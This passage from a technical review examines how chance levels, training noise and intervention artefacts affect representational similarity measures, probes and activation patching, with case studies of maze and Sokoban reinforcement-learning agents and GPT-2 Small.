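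For CKA with width $d$ and $n$ samples, the numerator averages about $nd^2$ and the denominator about $n^2d + nd^2$, so the chance score is roughly $d/(n+d)$. Correlations between real units reduce the effective width and usually lower this score. The CCA columns follow from the Wachter law until the two subspaces begin to overlap. Once the width reaches the number of samples, $n-1$ correlations equal 1 and any others equal 0. Mean CCA averages all $d$ correlations, so it equals $(n-1)/d$, while PWCCA gives no weight to the modes with zero correlation.

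SVCCA avoids the effect only because Gröger and colleagues kept a fixed, small number of directions. The original rule of keeping 99 per cent of the variance would retain more directions in a wider layer, which would raise the chance level. Their PWCCA also differs from the original, because they weight each mode by adding up the absolute values of its canonical sum across the samples. If the canonical sums all have the same variance, these weights are nearly equal and the score is close to mean CCA, so results from the two versions may not be comparable.

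Width inflates CKA even when the networks are related. Gröger and colleagues prove this for two networks that share part of a random signal and have a true CKA of $\rho^2$. With a fixed number of samples, the measured CKA approaches 1 as the width grows, however small $\rho^2$ is.

### Calibration and the claim of convergence

These chance levels matter for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, Huh and colleagues' 2024 proposal that networks come to represent the world in the same way as they grow, even if one learns from images and another from text. Larger models are usually wider, so their raw similarity scores would rise even if their representations did not become more alike. They also have more layers, and researchers often report the best match among all pairs of layers, which rises by chance with the number of pairs.

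Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects with a permutation test. They shuffle the samples of one network at least 200 times and take as a threshold $\tau$ the value that only 5 per cent of scores exceed. The calibrated score is

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\ 0\right).$$

If $\tau$ equals the chance level in the table, a CKA of 0.75 at a width of 2,048 and a CKA of 0.50 at a width of 512 both become 0.25 after calibration. When the reported score is the maximum over layers, they apply the same shuffle to every layer and recompute the maximum. In their simulations, calibrating each pair of layers separately and then taking the maximum left the score inflated.

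They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 images with matching text. They then measured how strongly each score correlated with the capability of the language model, before and after calibration:

| Score | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with an analytic bias correction | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Shared nearest neighbours | 0.85 | 0.84 |

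The Procrustes row comes from a smaller set of 48 pairs. The last row gives the share of each sample's ten nearest neighbours in one network that are also among its ten nearest in the other. For unrelated networks this share averages $10/1023$, or about 1 per cent, at any width.

All 204 pairs were significantly more similar than chance on both kinds of score, so vision and language models have something in common. Calibration removes most of the support for the claim that their overall geometry becomes more alike as models improve. Gröger and colleagues write that calibrated CKA shows no systematic increase, although a correlation of 0.45 is not close to zero. The claim that more capable models increasingly agree on which samples are neighbours is almost as well supported as before, and they call this narrower claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. The agreement does not extend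 to the distances between samples, because a version of CKA that emphasises small distances showed no alignment after calibration.

Calibration tests only whether two networks are more similar than they would be with mismatched samples, and networks that receive the same inputs can pass this test easily. Gröger and colleagues found that calibrated CKA stayed at zero for unrelated random networks with shared inputs, but this cannot hold for every score and network. For example, two untrained linear networks that are wider than their input both retain all of it, so CCA finds a correlation of 1 for every input dimension. To attribute similarity to training, a researcher therefore also needs an untrained network for comparison. For recordings of agents, the shuffling used in calibration also has to keep whole episodes together.

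### Noise in the training data

Even after correction for chance, a low score between two networks may reflect the quality of their training data. In *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, Umar and Laio (2026) trained pairs of identical networks on separate datasets drawn from the same source. "Sample size" in the title means the number of training examples, whereas the chance levels above depend on the number of samples used to compare the networks.

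In the simplest case, the target is a linear function of $d$ inputs plus noise, and each network has two linear layers. Let $S$ be the ratio of signal variance to noise variance and $\alpha$ the number of training examples divided by $d$. Under simplifying assumptions about the inputs and weights, the correlation between what the two networks learn is

$$\rho^* = \begin{cases}\dfrac{S}{S + 1/(\alpha-1)} & \alpha > 1\\[2ex] \dfrac{\alpha S}{S + 1/(1-\alpha)} & \alpha < 1.\end{cases}$$

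With $S = 5$, this gives 0.36 at $\alpha = 0.5$, 0 at $\alpha = 1$, 0.33 at $\alpha = 1.1$ and 0.83 at $\alpha = 2$. The minimum is at the interpolation threshold, $\alpha = 1$, where the network has just enough parameters to fit every training example exactly. Some directions of the input hardly vary in the training data, and fitting the noise along them requires very large weights, which differ between the two datasets.

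Umar and Laio measured alignment by how well a sample's nearest neighbour in one network predicts its neighbours in the other. They avoided SVCCA and CKA because these methods measure linear correspondence, which suits curved representations poorly. Simulations matched the formula. Nonlinear networks showed the same dip in alignment, though it did not fall to zero. Image classifiers also showed the dip, with randomly changed labels serving as the noise.

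When the networks had far fewer training examples than parameters, those trained on cleaner data were more alike but predicted worse. This limits an earlier result by Morcos and colleagues, who found that wider image classifiers were more similar to each other than narrower ones. Similarity also tracked test accuracy so closely (a correlation of −0.96 between CCA distance and accuracy) that they suggested using it to predict accuracy. Width alone probably did not create that pattern, because they compared 128 filters from every network, whatever its width. But similarity may track accuracy this way only among networks that differ mainly in width.

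### Finding the dimensions that track a task variable

A similarity score does not identify what two networks share. Suppose two Breakout agents each have 128 hidden units and both encode the ball's velocity perfectly in two dimensions, but are otherwise unrelated. With unlimited data, their mean CCA would be $2/128$, or about 0.02. If they shared everything except the velocity, mean CCA would be about 0.98. CKA could be high or low in either case, depending on how much of the variance the velocity accounts for. Any of these scores could mislead a researcher who wants to know whether both agents encode velocity.

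The individual modes are more useful than their average. For example, one can test on fresh episodes whether the canonical variates that two agents share predict velocity. Running CCA separately between each agent's activations and the task variables is more direct.

Raghu and colleagues came close to this when they correlated each layer of an image classifier with the network's final score for a single class, such as "fire engine" or a breed of dog. With only one target column, the analysis is a multiple regression. The correlation rose earlier in the network for fire engines than for dogs, and its curve across layers was nearly identical for similar breeds. These curves show where information about a class becomes linearly available, provided that differences in chance level between layers do not distort the comparison.

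For a recurrent agent, the result may also depend on the time step. Morcos and colleagues compared the hidden states of recurrent language models at different positions in a sequence and found that early states had little in common with late ones, even after the best linear alignment. So a direction that tracks a task variable early in an episode may not track it later, and a score computed over all time steps would not show the change.

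These comparisons do not show whether a network uses the dimensions they find. Raghu and colleagues tested this by running SVCCA between the same layer of two image classifiers trained from different seeds, then removing everything from the layer except its top shared directions. With 25 of 512 directions kept and no retraining, the classifier was nearly as accurate as before. Reaching the same accuracy with random units, or with the most active ones, required keeping far more than 25. The shared directions therefore carried most of the information the later layers needed. Raghu and colleagues did not test the same number of leading principal components, so the directions may have mattered because they had high variance rather than because the two networks shared them.

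## Changing the aligned dimensions in the maze agents

An intervention is a deliberate change to a network's activations, made to see whether its behaviour changes. Raghu and colleagues carried one out when they removed directions from an image classifier and checked what it could still do. In both maze studies, the researchers intervened by altering the hidden-state directions that correlated with the agent's route, then measured how quickly the agent settled on a good path.

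### Why a correlated direction may have no effect

The output layer of the 2025 maze agent turns 128 activations into four scores, one for each move. Only the differences between the scores affect the agent's choice, and four scores have three independent differences. So at any one step, only three dimensions of the hidden state affect the move, and changes in the other 125 have no immediate effect.

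Those changes can still affect later moves, because the hidden state carries forward. To first order, a small change $v$ at time $t$ alters the scores $k$ steps later by

$$W\,J_{t+k}\cdots J_{t+1}\,v,$$

where $W$ holds the weights of the output layer and $J_i$ holds the derivatives of the hidden state at step $i$ with respect to the hidden state one step earlier. If this product leaves the differences between the scores unchanged at every later step, including $Wv$ at the current one, the direction $v$ has no effect on behaviour.

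CCA uses neither $W$ nor $J$, so a trace of recent observations could have a correlation of 0.9 with the route even if it fades before the agent needs it and never influences a move.

### Implanting a remembered route

An agent that enters a maze with a blank hidden state first has to search for the goal. If the researchers instead give it the hidden state of an agent that has already settled into a good route through that maze, it should be able to follow the route at once. Li and colleagues used this to test which directions carry the memory, in a GRU trained by evolution strategy. Their procedure has four steps:

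1. Take a settled hidden state $h^*$ and compute its canonical coordinates, the values of its canonical weighted sums.
2. Replace either the top $K$ coordinates or all the others with random noise.
3. Convert the result back into activations with the pseudo-inverse of the weight matrix, which gives the smallest hidden state with those coordinates.
4. Start an episode from that hidden state and record how long the agent takes to settle on a successful route.

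| Starting hidden state | Top modes | Other modes | Most common settling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold start | blank | blank | about 250 steps |
| Full state | from $h^*$ | from $h^*$ | about 50 steps |
| Top modes kept | from $h^*$ | random | about 50 steps |
| Top modes randomised | random | from $h^*$ | about 250 steps |

The third row is a sufficiency test, which keeps the candidate directions and destroys everything else, and the fourth is a necessity test, which does the reverse. The researchers conclude that the top modes drive the learned behaviour and that the remaining dimensions are "causally irrelevant for this task".

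*Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments*, a 2025 article by Jin and Liu, reports the same four peaks for the same kind of agent. The two articles may describe a single experiment, so the second cannot safely be counted as a replication. Both give histograms and the approximate positions of their peaks, but no averages or measures of spread.

The introduction to the 2025 article makes a different claim, that perturbing the top dimensions "doubles path length and halves success". Unperturbed agents reached the goal in 96 per cent of 10,000 new mazes, so halving would mean a success rate of about 48 per cent. The results section gives no figures for this effect. It states only, without numbers, that path lengths fell and success rates rose after an injection.

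The histograms don't support the claim either. Jin and Liu write that performance "collapses" when they randomise the top modes, but the agent only loses the benefit of the implant. It then takes as long to settle as an agent starting cold, with no experience of the maze.

### What the implant shows

The sufficiency result is the more informative of the two. With everything else random, only the top modes could provide information about the maze at the first step. The agent still skipped most of its search, so those modes must contain enough of the route for the network to use it.

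The necessity result is harder to interpret. The other modes may have held too little information about the route to be useful, or they may have held a usable copy that the random values in the top modes overrode. Setting the top modes to their average values instead of noise would help distinguish these explanations.

Neither result shows that a running agent depends on the top modes. The researchers changed the hidden state once, before the first move, and an agent that has built up its own memory by exploring may store or use that memory differently. Testing this would require changing the modes during an episode. Jin and Liu mention applying interventions continuously and intermittently, which may be the basis for the claim in their introduction, but they report no separate results for those runs.

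In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues disturbed the hidden state of settled agents by adding random noise at one time step. In the mazes, the hidden state soon returned to its original cycle. In two Procgen games, Bossfight and Bigfish, recovery could take much longer, perhaps because moving enemies and prey keep the observations from repeating. This experiment hardly tests the top modes, because the noise was equally strong in every direction. In a network of 256 units, only about 4 per cent of the noise's squared size would fall within any given ten dimensions.

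If the network corrects a disturbance within a few steps, a single change along an aligned direction may have no visible effect on behaviour even when the agent relies on that direction. To test for this reliance, the researcher would have to reapply the change at every step.

The experiment also lacks a simple control, implanting a settled state from a different maze. Settled hidden states might share a general feature that makes an agent stop searching and commit to a path. If a state from the wrong maze also shortened the search, part of the benefit would not come from remembering a particular route.

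### How many modes, and how much noise

Li and colleagues do not give $K$, the number of modes they kept or randomised. Jin and Liu typically selected the top 5 to 10. The value of $K$ affects how to interpret the fourth condition, because all of the first ten modes correlated with the route pictures at 0.7 or more. If $K$ was 5, the agent in that condition still had five intact modes with high correlations and gained nothing from them, which would be direct evidence that a high correlation does not make a mode useful. Plotting settling time against $K$, starting at $K = 1$, would show where the benefit begins.

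Jin and Liu say they sometimes chose the dimensions with the largest variances or gradients instead of the highest correlations. Any of these choices might produce the same histograms. To attribute the effect to canonical directions in particular, one has to repeat the experiment with the same number of leading principal components, and again with the same number of random directions. The 2025 article reports negligible gains from signals in random or weakly correlated dimensions but gives no numbers. Neither article reports a comparison with principal components.

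The size of the noise is a further problem, because CCA rescales every canonical sum to variance 1. When CCA retains every direction of the hidden state, the state equals its average plus $\sum_k z_k\,p_k$, where $z_k$ is the $k$-th canonical coordinate and $p_k = \Sigma_{xx}a_k$ is the pattern that belongs to the weights $a_k$. Replacing the coordinates in a set $S$ with independent noise of variance 1 moves the hidden state by an average squared distance of

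$$2\sum_{k\in S}\lVert p_k\rVert^2,$$

which is twice the variance that those modes account for.

If the top ten modes account for 80 per cent of the hidden state's variance, randomising them moves the state twice as far as randomising all the others. The fourth condition would then disturb the state much more than the third, so its worse result would be unsurprising. If the top ten modes account for only 10 per cent, randomising the others moves the state three times as far as randomising the top ten, and the results would be far more impressive. The articles don't report the modes' shares of the variance or the scale of the noise. The high correlation between route distances and hidden-state distances in another maze agent hints at the first case.

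Converting back to activations can also lose information. If PCA discarded some components before CCA, the pseudo-inverse cannot restore them from the canonical coordinates. The fourth condition would then have removed those components as well as the top modes, although Li and colleagues describe the rest of the state as intact. The full-state condition doesn't test for this loss, because the researchers injected $h^*$ directly. They could test for it by converting $h^*$ to canonical coordinates and back without adding noise, then checking whether the agent still settles in about 50 steps.

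Finally, $h^*$ itself is uncertain because the researchers fitted the CCA to hidden states averaged over whole cycles. A state from a single moment also encodes where the agent is along its route, and the canonical weights were not fitted to that variation.

### Dormant pathways

Even a well-controlled change can produce the expected behaviour by an unexpected route through the network. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, studied this problem in activation patching, which copies part of a network's activations from one input into its run on another. To patch along a single direction $v$ of length 1, the researcher replaces the activation vector $h$ with

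$$h + (v^\top h' - v^\top h)\,v,$$

where $h'$ is the activation vector for the other input.

Their smallest example is a network with three hidden units that outputs its input. For an input $x$, the hidden state is $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is 0 times the first unit, plus 2 times the second, plus the third. Units 1 and 3 both correlate perfectly with the input, so CCA could not distinguish them, but only unit 3 affects the output. Unit 1 is disconnected, and unit 2 is dormant, since it is always 0 but would change the output if activated.

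Patching along the direction midway between units 1 and 2, from an input of 5 into an input of 1, changes the hidden state from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output becomes $2\times 2 + 1 = 5$. We would expect this output if the patch had overwritten the network's record of its input, but unit 3, which normally carries that record, still holds 1. The patch has instead activated the dormant unit 2, because the two inputs produce different values in the disconnected unit 1.

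Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in the language model GPT-2 Small. Each test sentence introduces two people, such as Mary and John, and stops just before naming the person John hands something to, so the correct next word is Mary. They searched for a direction that encodes which name comes first, using distributed alignment search. This method trains a direction so that patching along it changes the model's answer as intended. They scored each patch by how much it reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction of 100 per cent leaves no preference on average.

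In one layer that earlier work had found unimportant for the task, patching along the trained direction reduced the preference by 46.7 per cent. Removing the part of the direction that the next set of weights ignores shrank that reduction to 13.5 per cent, and patching the whole layer strengthened the right answer by 8 per cent. In the residual stream, the main channel that connects the model's layers, the same three patches reduced the preference by 140.7, 127.5 and 123.6 per cent, so the direction's effect there did not come from a part that later weights ignore. The unimportant layer still contained an effective direction even after its weights were replaced with random numbers.

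### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who developed distributed alignment search, objected to the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They applied the same test to unit 3 of the small network, which does carry the signal. When they removed the part of its direction that the output ignores, patching from 5 into 1 gave 1.8 instead of 5. Only 20 per cent of the effect remained, so the test would also label this genuine direction an illusion.

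That figure depends on whether the remaining part of the direction is rescaled. Wu and colleagues left it at its reduced length of about 0.45. Rescaled to length 1, it produces the full output of 5, although according to a footnote in the reply, rescaling should make unit 3 look worse. But the misleading direction passes the test just as easily, keeping 40 per cent of its effect without rescaling and 100 per cent with it. The test therefore cannot distinguish the two directions in this network, with or without rescaling, which supports the reply's broader point.

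Wu and colleagues explain the failure geometrically. Inputs make activations vary along some surface, which can extend in directions that the next layer ignores. A faithful representation can therefore have a large ignored part. Makelov and colleagues had already conceded that rotating the coordinates of the small network swaps the roles of the genuine and misleading directions. To make their case for GPT-2, they assume that its components are meaningful units and argue that it is implausible for every intervening layer to contain signals that happen to cancel.

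The reply also criticises the measure of success. A patch that lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 can score about 50 per cent without changing the answer. The patch in the unimportant layer scored 46.7 per cent but changed only 4.2 per cent of answers. Makelov and colleagues respond that several components often contribute to one answer, so three such shifts together could change it.

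The two groups disagree less about the language model than their papers' titles suggest. Wu and colleagues also found that a patch in the unimportant layer changed about 4 per cent of answers, compared with 70 per cent for a patch in the residual stream, and concluded that the layer holds hardly any information about name position. Atticus Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, also co-wrote the conference version by Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024).

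In the maze agents, CCA chooses directions by correlation alone, without optimising for an effect on behaviour, so it is less likely than distributed alignment search to find a dormant pathway. The agent's memory also has to pass through the hidden state, so no other channel can carry it around the intervention. But replacing coordinates with noise can still push the network into states it never reaches by itself.

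### States outside the normal range

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily this happens. Suppose natural activations fill a disc of radius $r$ around their average. Taking the first coordinate from the point $(r, 0)$ and the second from $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which lies $r\sqrt2$ from the centre and outside the disc. The paper proves that patching coordinates can produce such points for any shape except a box aligned with the axes. The maze agents' hidden states formed rings when projected to a few dimensions, so mixing real and random coordinates could easily move a state off its ring. Canonical coordinates are uncorrelated, but some combinations of their values may still be impossible.

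Leaving the normal range is harmless if later computation ignores the difference, but in another of their examples the difference affects the output. A small network assigns inputs to class A when any of three units is active, and the third is never active for a natural input. When the researchers add the average difference between the two classes to a class B state, the network switches to class A as expected. For one of the two kinds of class B state, however, it switches only because the third unit becomes active. In an extended version, the same change can also make the network choose a third class in some contexts, while looking harmless in others. Grant and colleagues therefore recommend reporting how far altered states are from natural ones and testing interventions in several contexts.

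They also tried to reduce the problem by training the directions to pull each altered state towards the average of natural states that already had the desired values. In an artificial task, this cut the distance between altered and natural states along the relevant dimensions from 0.032 to 0.007, while the intervention still worked more than 99 per cent of the time. Directions trained this way also transferred better to new classes. Staying close to natural states lowers the risk of activating a hidden pathway but does not eliminate it.

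Other work from 2025 has tried to give such tests a common basis. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) describe patching, alignment search and steering in one causal framework, in which an explanation can be more or less faithful to a network. *MIB* (2025) is a benchmark for comparing methods that locate a mechanism and check it causally.

### A stronger test for the maze agent

A better experiment would predict a particular wrong turn rather than a slower search, because almost any damage to memory could slow the search. The researcher could build mazes with two equally short routes to the goal, one starting left at a fork and the other right, and train one copy of the agent on each route. If the top modes encode the route, transferring their values from the right-hand copy to the left-hand copy should make the left-hand copy turn right, which random damage would rarely do.

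The change should come several steps before the fork. Hidden states that encoded only the correct actions also produced three high canonical correlations, so some top modes may just push the agent towards a particular move. An immediate turn could result from that push. A correct turn some steps later, with ordinary moves in between, would be better evidence that the agent remembers a route.

To vary the strength of the change, the researcher can shift the hidden state $h$ towards the donor state $h'$ by a fraction $\gamma$:

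$$h_\gamma = h + \gamma \sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(a_k^\top h' - a_k^\top h\right)p_k.$$

Because $a_j^\top p_k$ is 1 when $j = k$ and 0 otherwise, this moves the chosen canonical sums and leaves the others unchanged. Raising $\gamma$ from 0 to 1 should make the right turn steadily more likely, or make the agent switch to it at a consistent threshold. The network may correct a single change, so the researcher should apply the change once in some runs and reapply it at every step until the fork in others.

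Random control directions are best tested twice, once with a change of the same length as the canonical one and once with a change of the same number of standard deviations. Activations may hardly vary along a random direction, so a change of the same length could be ten standard deviations instead of one. Matching the number of standard deviations would then make the random change much smaller in activation space. The same number of leading principal components and the next $K$ canonical modes are also needed as controls. If changing the principal components switches the turn just as reliably, the canonical modes have no special role.

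The donor and recipient should be at the same place in the same maze so that their current views match. For each altered state, the researcher should measure the distance to the nearest natural state and compare it with the usual distance between natural neighbours. The researcher can replace altered states that are too far from the natural ones with natural hidden states that have nearly the same values in the top modes. If the agent turns right only when the altered states are unusual, a dormant pathway is a likely explanation.

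Finally, the researcher should fit the canonical modes on one set of mazes, fix $K$ and the range of $\gamma$, and then run the test on new mazes with several independently trained agents. Wu and colleagues criticised an experiment in which Makelov and colleagues trained a direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. The same criticism would apply to a route implant that works only in the mazes used to find it.

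## A Sokoban agent: supervised probes and steering

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) came close to running the missing maze experiment, in which changing the hidden state should produce one particular turn. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, they studied a Sokoban agent using linear probes instead of CCA. They chose two task variables in advance, trained the probes to find them in the network, and added the probes' directions to the activations to send the agent along a different route.

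The agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which it moves around walls on an 8 by 8 grid and pushes four boxes onto four targets. It cannot pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Unlike the Breakout and maze agents, it sees everything relevant at every step. The question is therefore whether the network works out its moves in advance.

### Two concepts for every square

The network is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a recurrent design that Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. Each of its three layers has 32 activations for each square of the board, so the hidden state has the same layout as the board. The network updates this state three times before every move, in steps that Bush and colleagues call ticks. It has no built-in model for simulating moves, but it solves more of the difficult levels if it has to stand still for a few steps first, which suggested that it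 uses the extra ticks to plan.

Bush and colleagues define planning as forming possible sequences of actions, evaluating them by their predicted consequences, and acting on the result. They hypothesised that the network stores its plan square by square, using two concepts. One is the direction from which the agent will next enter the square, and the other is the direction in which it will next push a box off the square. Each concept has five classes: up, down, left, right and never. The correct class depends on what the agent does later, so the researchers could label a square only after the episode ended.

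A probe takes the 32 activations $g$ at a square, computes a score $w_k^\top g$ for each class $k$, and predicts the class with the highest score. It has only 160 weights, which are the same for every square. The researchers trained probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 episodes from separate levels. They also trained larger probes on 3 by 3 blocks of squares, and baseline probes on the raw board.

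Most squares belong to the class "never", so a probe could be highly accurate by always predicting it. The researchers therefore used the macro F1 score. For each class, F1 combines the share of the class's squares that the probe finds with the share of its predictions for that class that are right. Macro F1 is the average over the five classes. The ranges below cover the three layers.

| Probe input | Agent's entry direction | Box push direction |
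|---|---|---|
| Hidden state, one square | 0.80–0.86 | 0.87–0.93 |
| Raw board, one square | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Hidden state, 3 by 3 squares | 0.88–0.90 | 0.94–0.95 |
| Raw board, 3 by 3 squares | 0.46 | 0.52 |

On the hidden state, the larger probes do only slightly better, so most of the information about a square is stored at that square. The one-square baseline is very easy to beat because a square of the raw board has only seven possible contents, which give no information about the walls and boxes around it, whereas the activations at that square combine information from across the board.

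Researchers can also use this method to reject a hypothesis. Bush and colleagues trained probes on a layer's entire hidden state to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead. These probes had 10,240 weights but did only a little better than probes on the raw board. The agent therefore probably does not store its plan as a list of moves, which the maze studies did not rule out for their agents. A linear probe could still have missed a nonlinear code for such a list.

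### Plans that change before the agent moves

When the researchers made the agent wait for five steps, the probes predicted its later behaviour better after each of the 15 extra ticks. This fits a search that gradually improves a plan, but the scores could also rise because information takes time to spread between squares.

A set of handmade levels gives more specific evidence. Each has one box beside a target at the entrance to a corridor, and another box and target at the far end. Pushing the first box onto the nearby target looks attractive but blocks the corridor. The agent needed no waiting steps to solve at least half of the levels when the corridor was 2 squares long, and three when it was 14 squares long. This is consistent with a search that works backwards from the far end, which would take longer in a longer corridor.

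The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans consists mainly of selected examples. In some, the decoded route first led a box into a dead end, then changed to a longer route that worked. In others, the researchers added a wall across the planned route, and the decoded plan changed to go around it. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, the plan changed in some levels but not in others.

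Bush and colleagues also compared versions of the agent saved during training. Versions with higher probe scores gained more from waiting. But both quantities improve with training, so they would correlate even if neither depended on the other.

### Steering with probe directions

To make the network represent a square as class $k$, the researchers added that class's weight vector to the activations there:

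$$g' = g + w_k.$$

They built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the agent, and 200 with a short and a long route for a box. Normally the agent takes the short route. At every step, they added the vector for "never" to the squares of the short route. They also added a direction vector at the start of the long route until the agent or the box had set off along it. They counted the intervention as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route.

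The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over five trained or five random probes, with standard deviations. The researchers scaled the random vectors to about the same length as the trained ones.

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, trained probes | 94.6 ± 0.5 | 90.1 ± 1.9 | 98.8 ± 0.0 |
| Agent's route, random probes | 33.7 ± 32.7 | 29.8 ± 36.8 | 27.8 ± 37.9 |
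| Box's route, trained probes | 56.2 ± 1.4 | 72.7 ± 1.1 | 80.6 ± 2.4 |
| Box's route, random probes | 31.5 ± 13.9 | 30.9 ± 25.8 | 4.1 ± 5.4 |

The trained probes steer the agent reliably, but results for the random ones vary widely. In layer 3, the five success rates for random vectors have a mean of 27.8% and a standard deviation of 37.9 percentage points, so at least one vector must have sent the agent along the long route more than two thirds of the time. This is probably because there are only two routes, so almost any strong disturbance of the short one may divert the agent to the long one. Without the changes to the short route, the success rate fell sharply for steering the agent and less for steering the box.

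For such cases, *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026), a study of language models, recommends dividing the difference from a control by the control's spread. For the box's route in layer 3, trained probes beat random vectors by 14 standard deviations. In the other five comparisons, the difference is 1.6 to 1.9 standard deviations. The box result in layer 3 is the best evidence that the direction's meaning matters, and the other comparisons need more than five random vectors.

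In another experiment, the researchers tried to improve the agent's play on 200 corridor levels that it could not solve without waiting. Adding probe vectors at the corridor entrance let it solve levels it otherwise failed. Damaging a network seldom improves its play, but a random disturbance could help here by delaying the push that makes a level unsolvable and giving the network more ticks.

The results on these levels also distinguish what a probe can decode from what the agent uses. The box probes were most accurate in layer 2, yet adding only box vectors there worked no better than adding random vectors. In a nine-layer version of the agent, steering a box worked much better in layer 6 than in layer 8, although the probes were somewhat more accurate in layer 8.

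The choice of vector may have weakened the steering. A probe's weights are a filter, which Haufe and colleagues distinguish from the pattern that a signal produces in the activations. In the two-unit network, adding the weights $(1, -1)$ raises the signal by 2 but also lowers the distractor by 1, whereas adding the pattern $(1, 0)$ raises the signal by 1 and leaves the distractor unchanged. Converting the probe vectors to patterns and repeating the experiment would require no new training.

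*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), a related study of DRC agents, criticizes the earlier evaluation for using simple levels, most of which need no long-term planning. This criticism applies to the steering experiments, which used handmade levels, but not to the probe scores in the first table, which are for levels from a standard collection. The related study tested its own probes on hard levels that a greedy player cannot solve.

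### What a high probe score leaves open

A probe is a trained model, so it may learn a task that the network neither performs nor uses. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced a way to measure this for language models. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. The network cannot have learned these labels, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

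On ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe identified parts of speech with 97.2 per cent accuracy and scored 71.2 per cent on the control task. A probe with a hidden layer was almost equally accurate, at 97.3 per cent, but scored 92.8 per cent on the control task, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points, compared with 26.0 for the linear probe. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy could also reverse their order. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4 points).

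*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that control tasks do not resemble natural language, because the best model for a control task is a pure memoriser. Control tasks are still used, and the interpretability review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents them as the baseline for probe accuracy.

Memorisation is a minor concern for the one-square Sokoban probes, which fit 160 weights to about 6.8 million labelled squares. A greater concern is that the labels might be decodable even from an untrained network, and a test with random labels cannot detect this. In *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (A S, Ranasinghe and Tam, 2025), linear probes decoded eleven chemical properties from the activations of a network that builds molecules step by step and is rewarded for how drug-like they are. Probes on an untrained network of the same design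 scored nearly the same for all eleven, with a difference of less than 0.005 for drug-likeness. The network's input already describes the atoms and bonds, and even random weights preserve much of that information.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes making this comparison routine. Its title refers to a brain-scanning study in which a standard analysis found apparent responses to social emotions in a dead fish. In the paper's example, a probe on an untrained language model predicted with better than trivial accuracy whether film reviews were positive. To test a result, a researcher can give the network new random weights many times, repeat the analysis on each copy, and check whether the trained network scores higher than the copies.

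Some findings clearly pass such a test. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looked for interpretable features in three language models and found average scores of 0.76 to 0.84 after training, compared with 0.60 to 0.68 for random weights. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) calls information decodable if a probe can extract it, and emergent only if training adds something beyond what a random network of the same design provides.

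By that standard, the Sokoban concepts are decodable, but the raw-board baseline cannot establish that they are emergent. The right comparison would feed the trained agent's games to an untrained DRC and probe it for the trained agent's later moves. Probe scores rose early in training, which suggests that training contributes. But the researchers labelled each saved version by its own behaviour, and a poor player's erratic moves are harder to predict from any activations. Steering gives better evidence, because changing information that the agent never used would not redirect it to a chosen route.

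### Foraging agents that learned to report their position

Training can also put a variable into the hidden state directly. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) trained agents to find food and water and avoid predators on a 96 by 96 grid. Linear decoders on the 512 recurrent units predicted an agent's position relative to its starting point better than chance up to 50 to 100 steps into the past and future. The researchers interpret this as a capacity for memory and planning.

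These agents, however, were also trained to output their current position. Without this objective, decoding fell to chance, which means that reward alone had not made position linearly readable from the hidden state. The objective did help the agents in large arenas, so the information was probably useful.

Decoding a future position is also weaker evidence of planning than decoding a Sokoban route. An agent that moves one square at a time is still nearby a few steps later, so its current position and heading already predict where it will be. The study's baseline used the average distance travelled. A stricter baseline would predict the future position from the agent's current position and recent movements, then measure how much the hidden state improves that prediction.

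### Probes and CCA on the same questions

| | Probes in the Sokoban study | CCA in the maze studies |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of variables | Two concepts named in advance | Combinations of 441 pixels, computed from the data |
| Directions | Five per concept, each with a name | Ten reported modes, mostly unnamed |
| Checks on the scores | Separate test levels, probes on the raw board | Artificial hidden states that give the right actions |
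| Predicted effect of an intervention | The agent solves the level by a particular route | The agent takes more or less time to settle on a route |

Supervised linear probes and CCA use closely related calculations. CCA with a single task variable is a regression, and CCA with one column for each class is linear discriminant analysis, a standard classification method. One could therefore run CCA on the Sokoban data, with the 32 activations at a square in $X$ and eight columns in $Y$, one for each direction of each concept. This would give up to eight modes and show whether the agent's route and the boxes' routes share directions in the hidden state, which separately trained probes do not directly measure.

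If each of the 3,000 training episodes supplied one independent sample, the largest chance correlation in this analysis would be about 0.15. It would rise to about 0.99 if the analysis covered the whole board at once, with 2,048 activations and 512 columns of labels. The probes avoid this problem by using the same weights at every square, which works only because the network's layout matches the board, whereas the maze agent's 128 units have no such layout.

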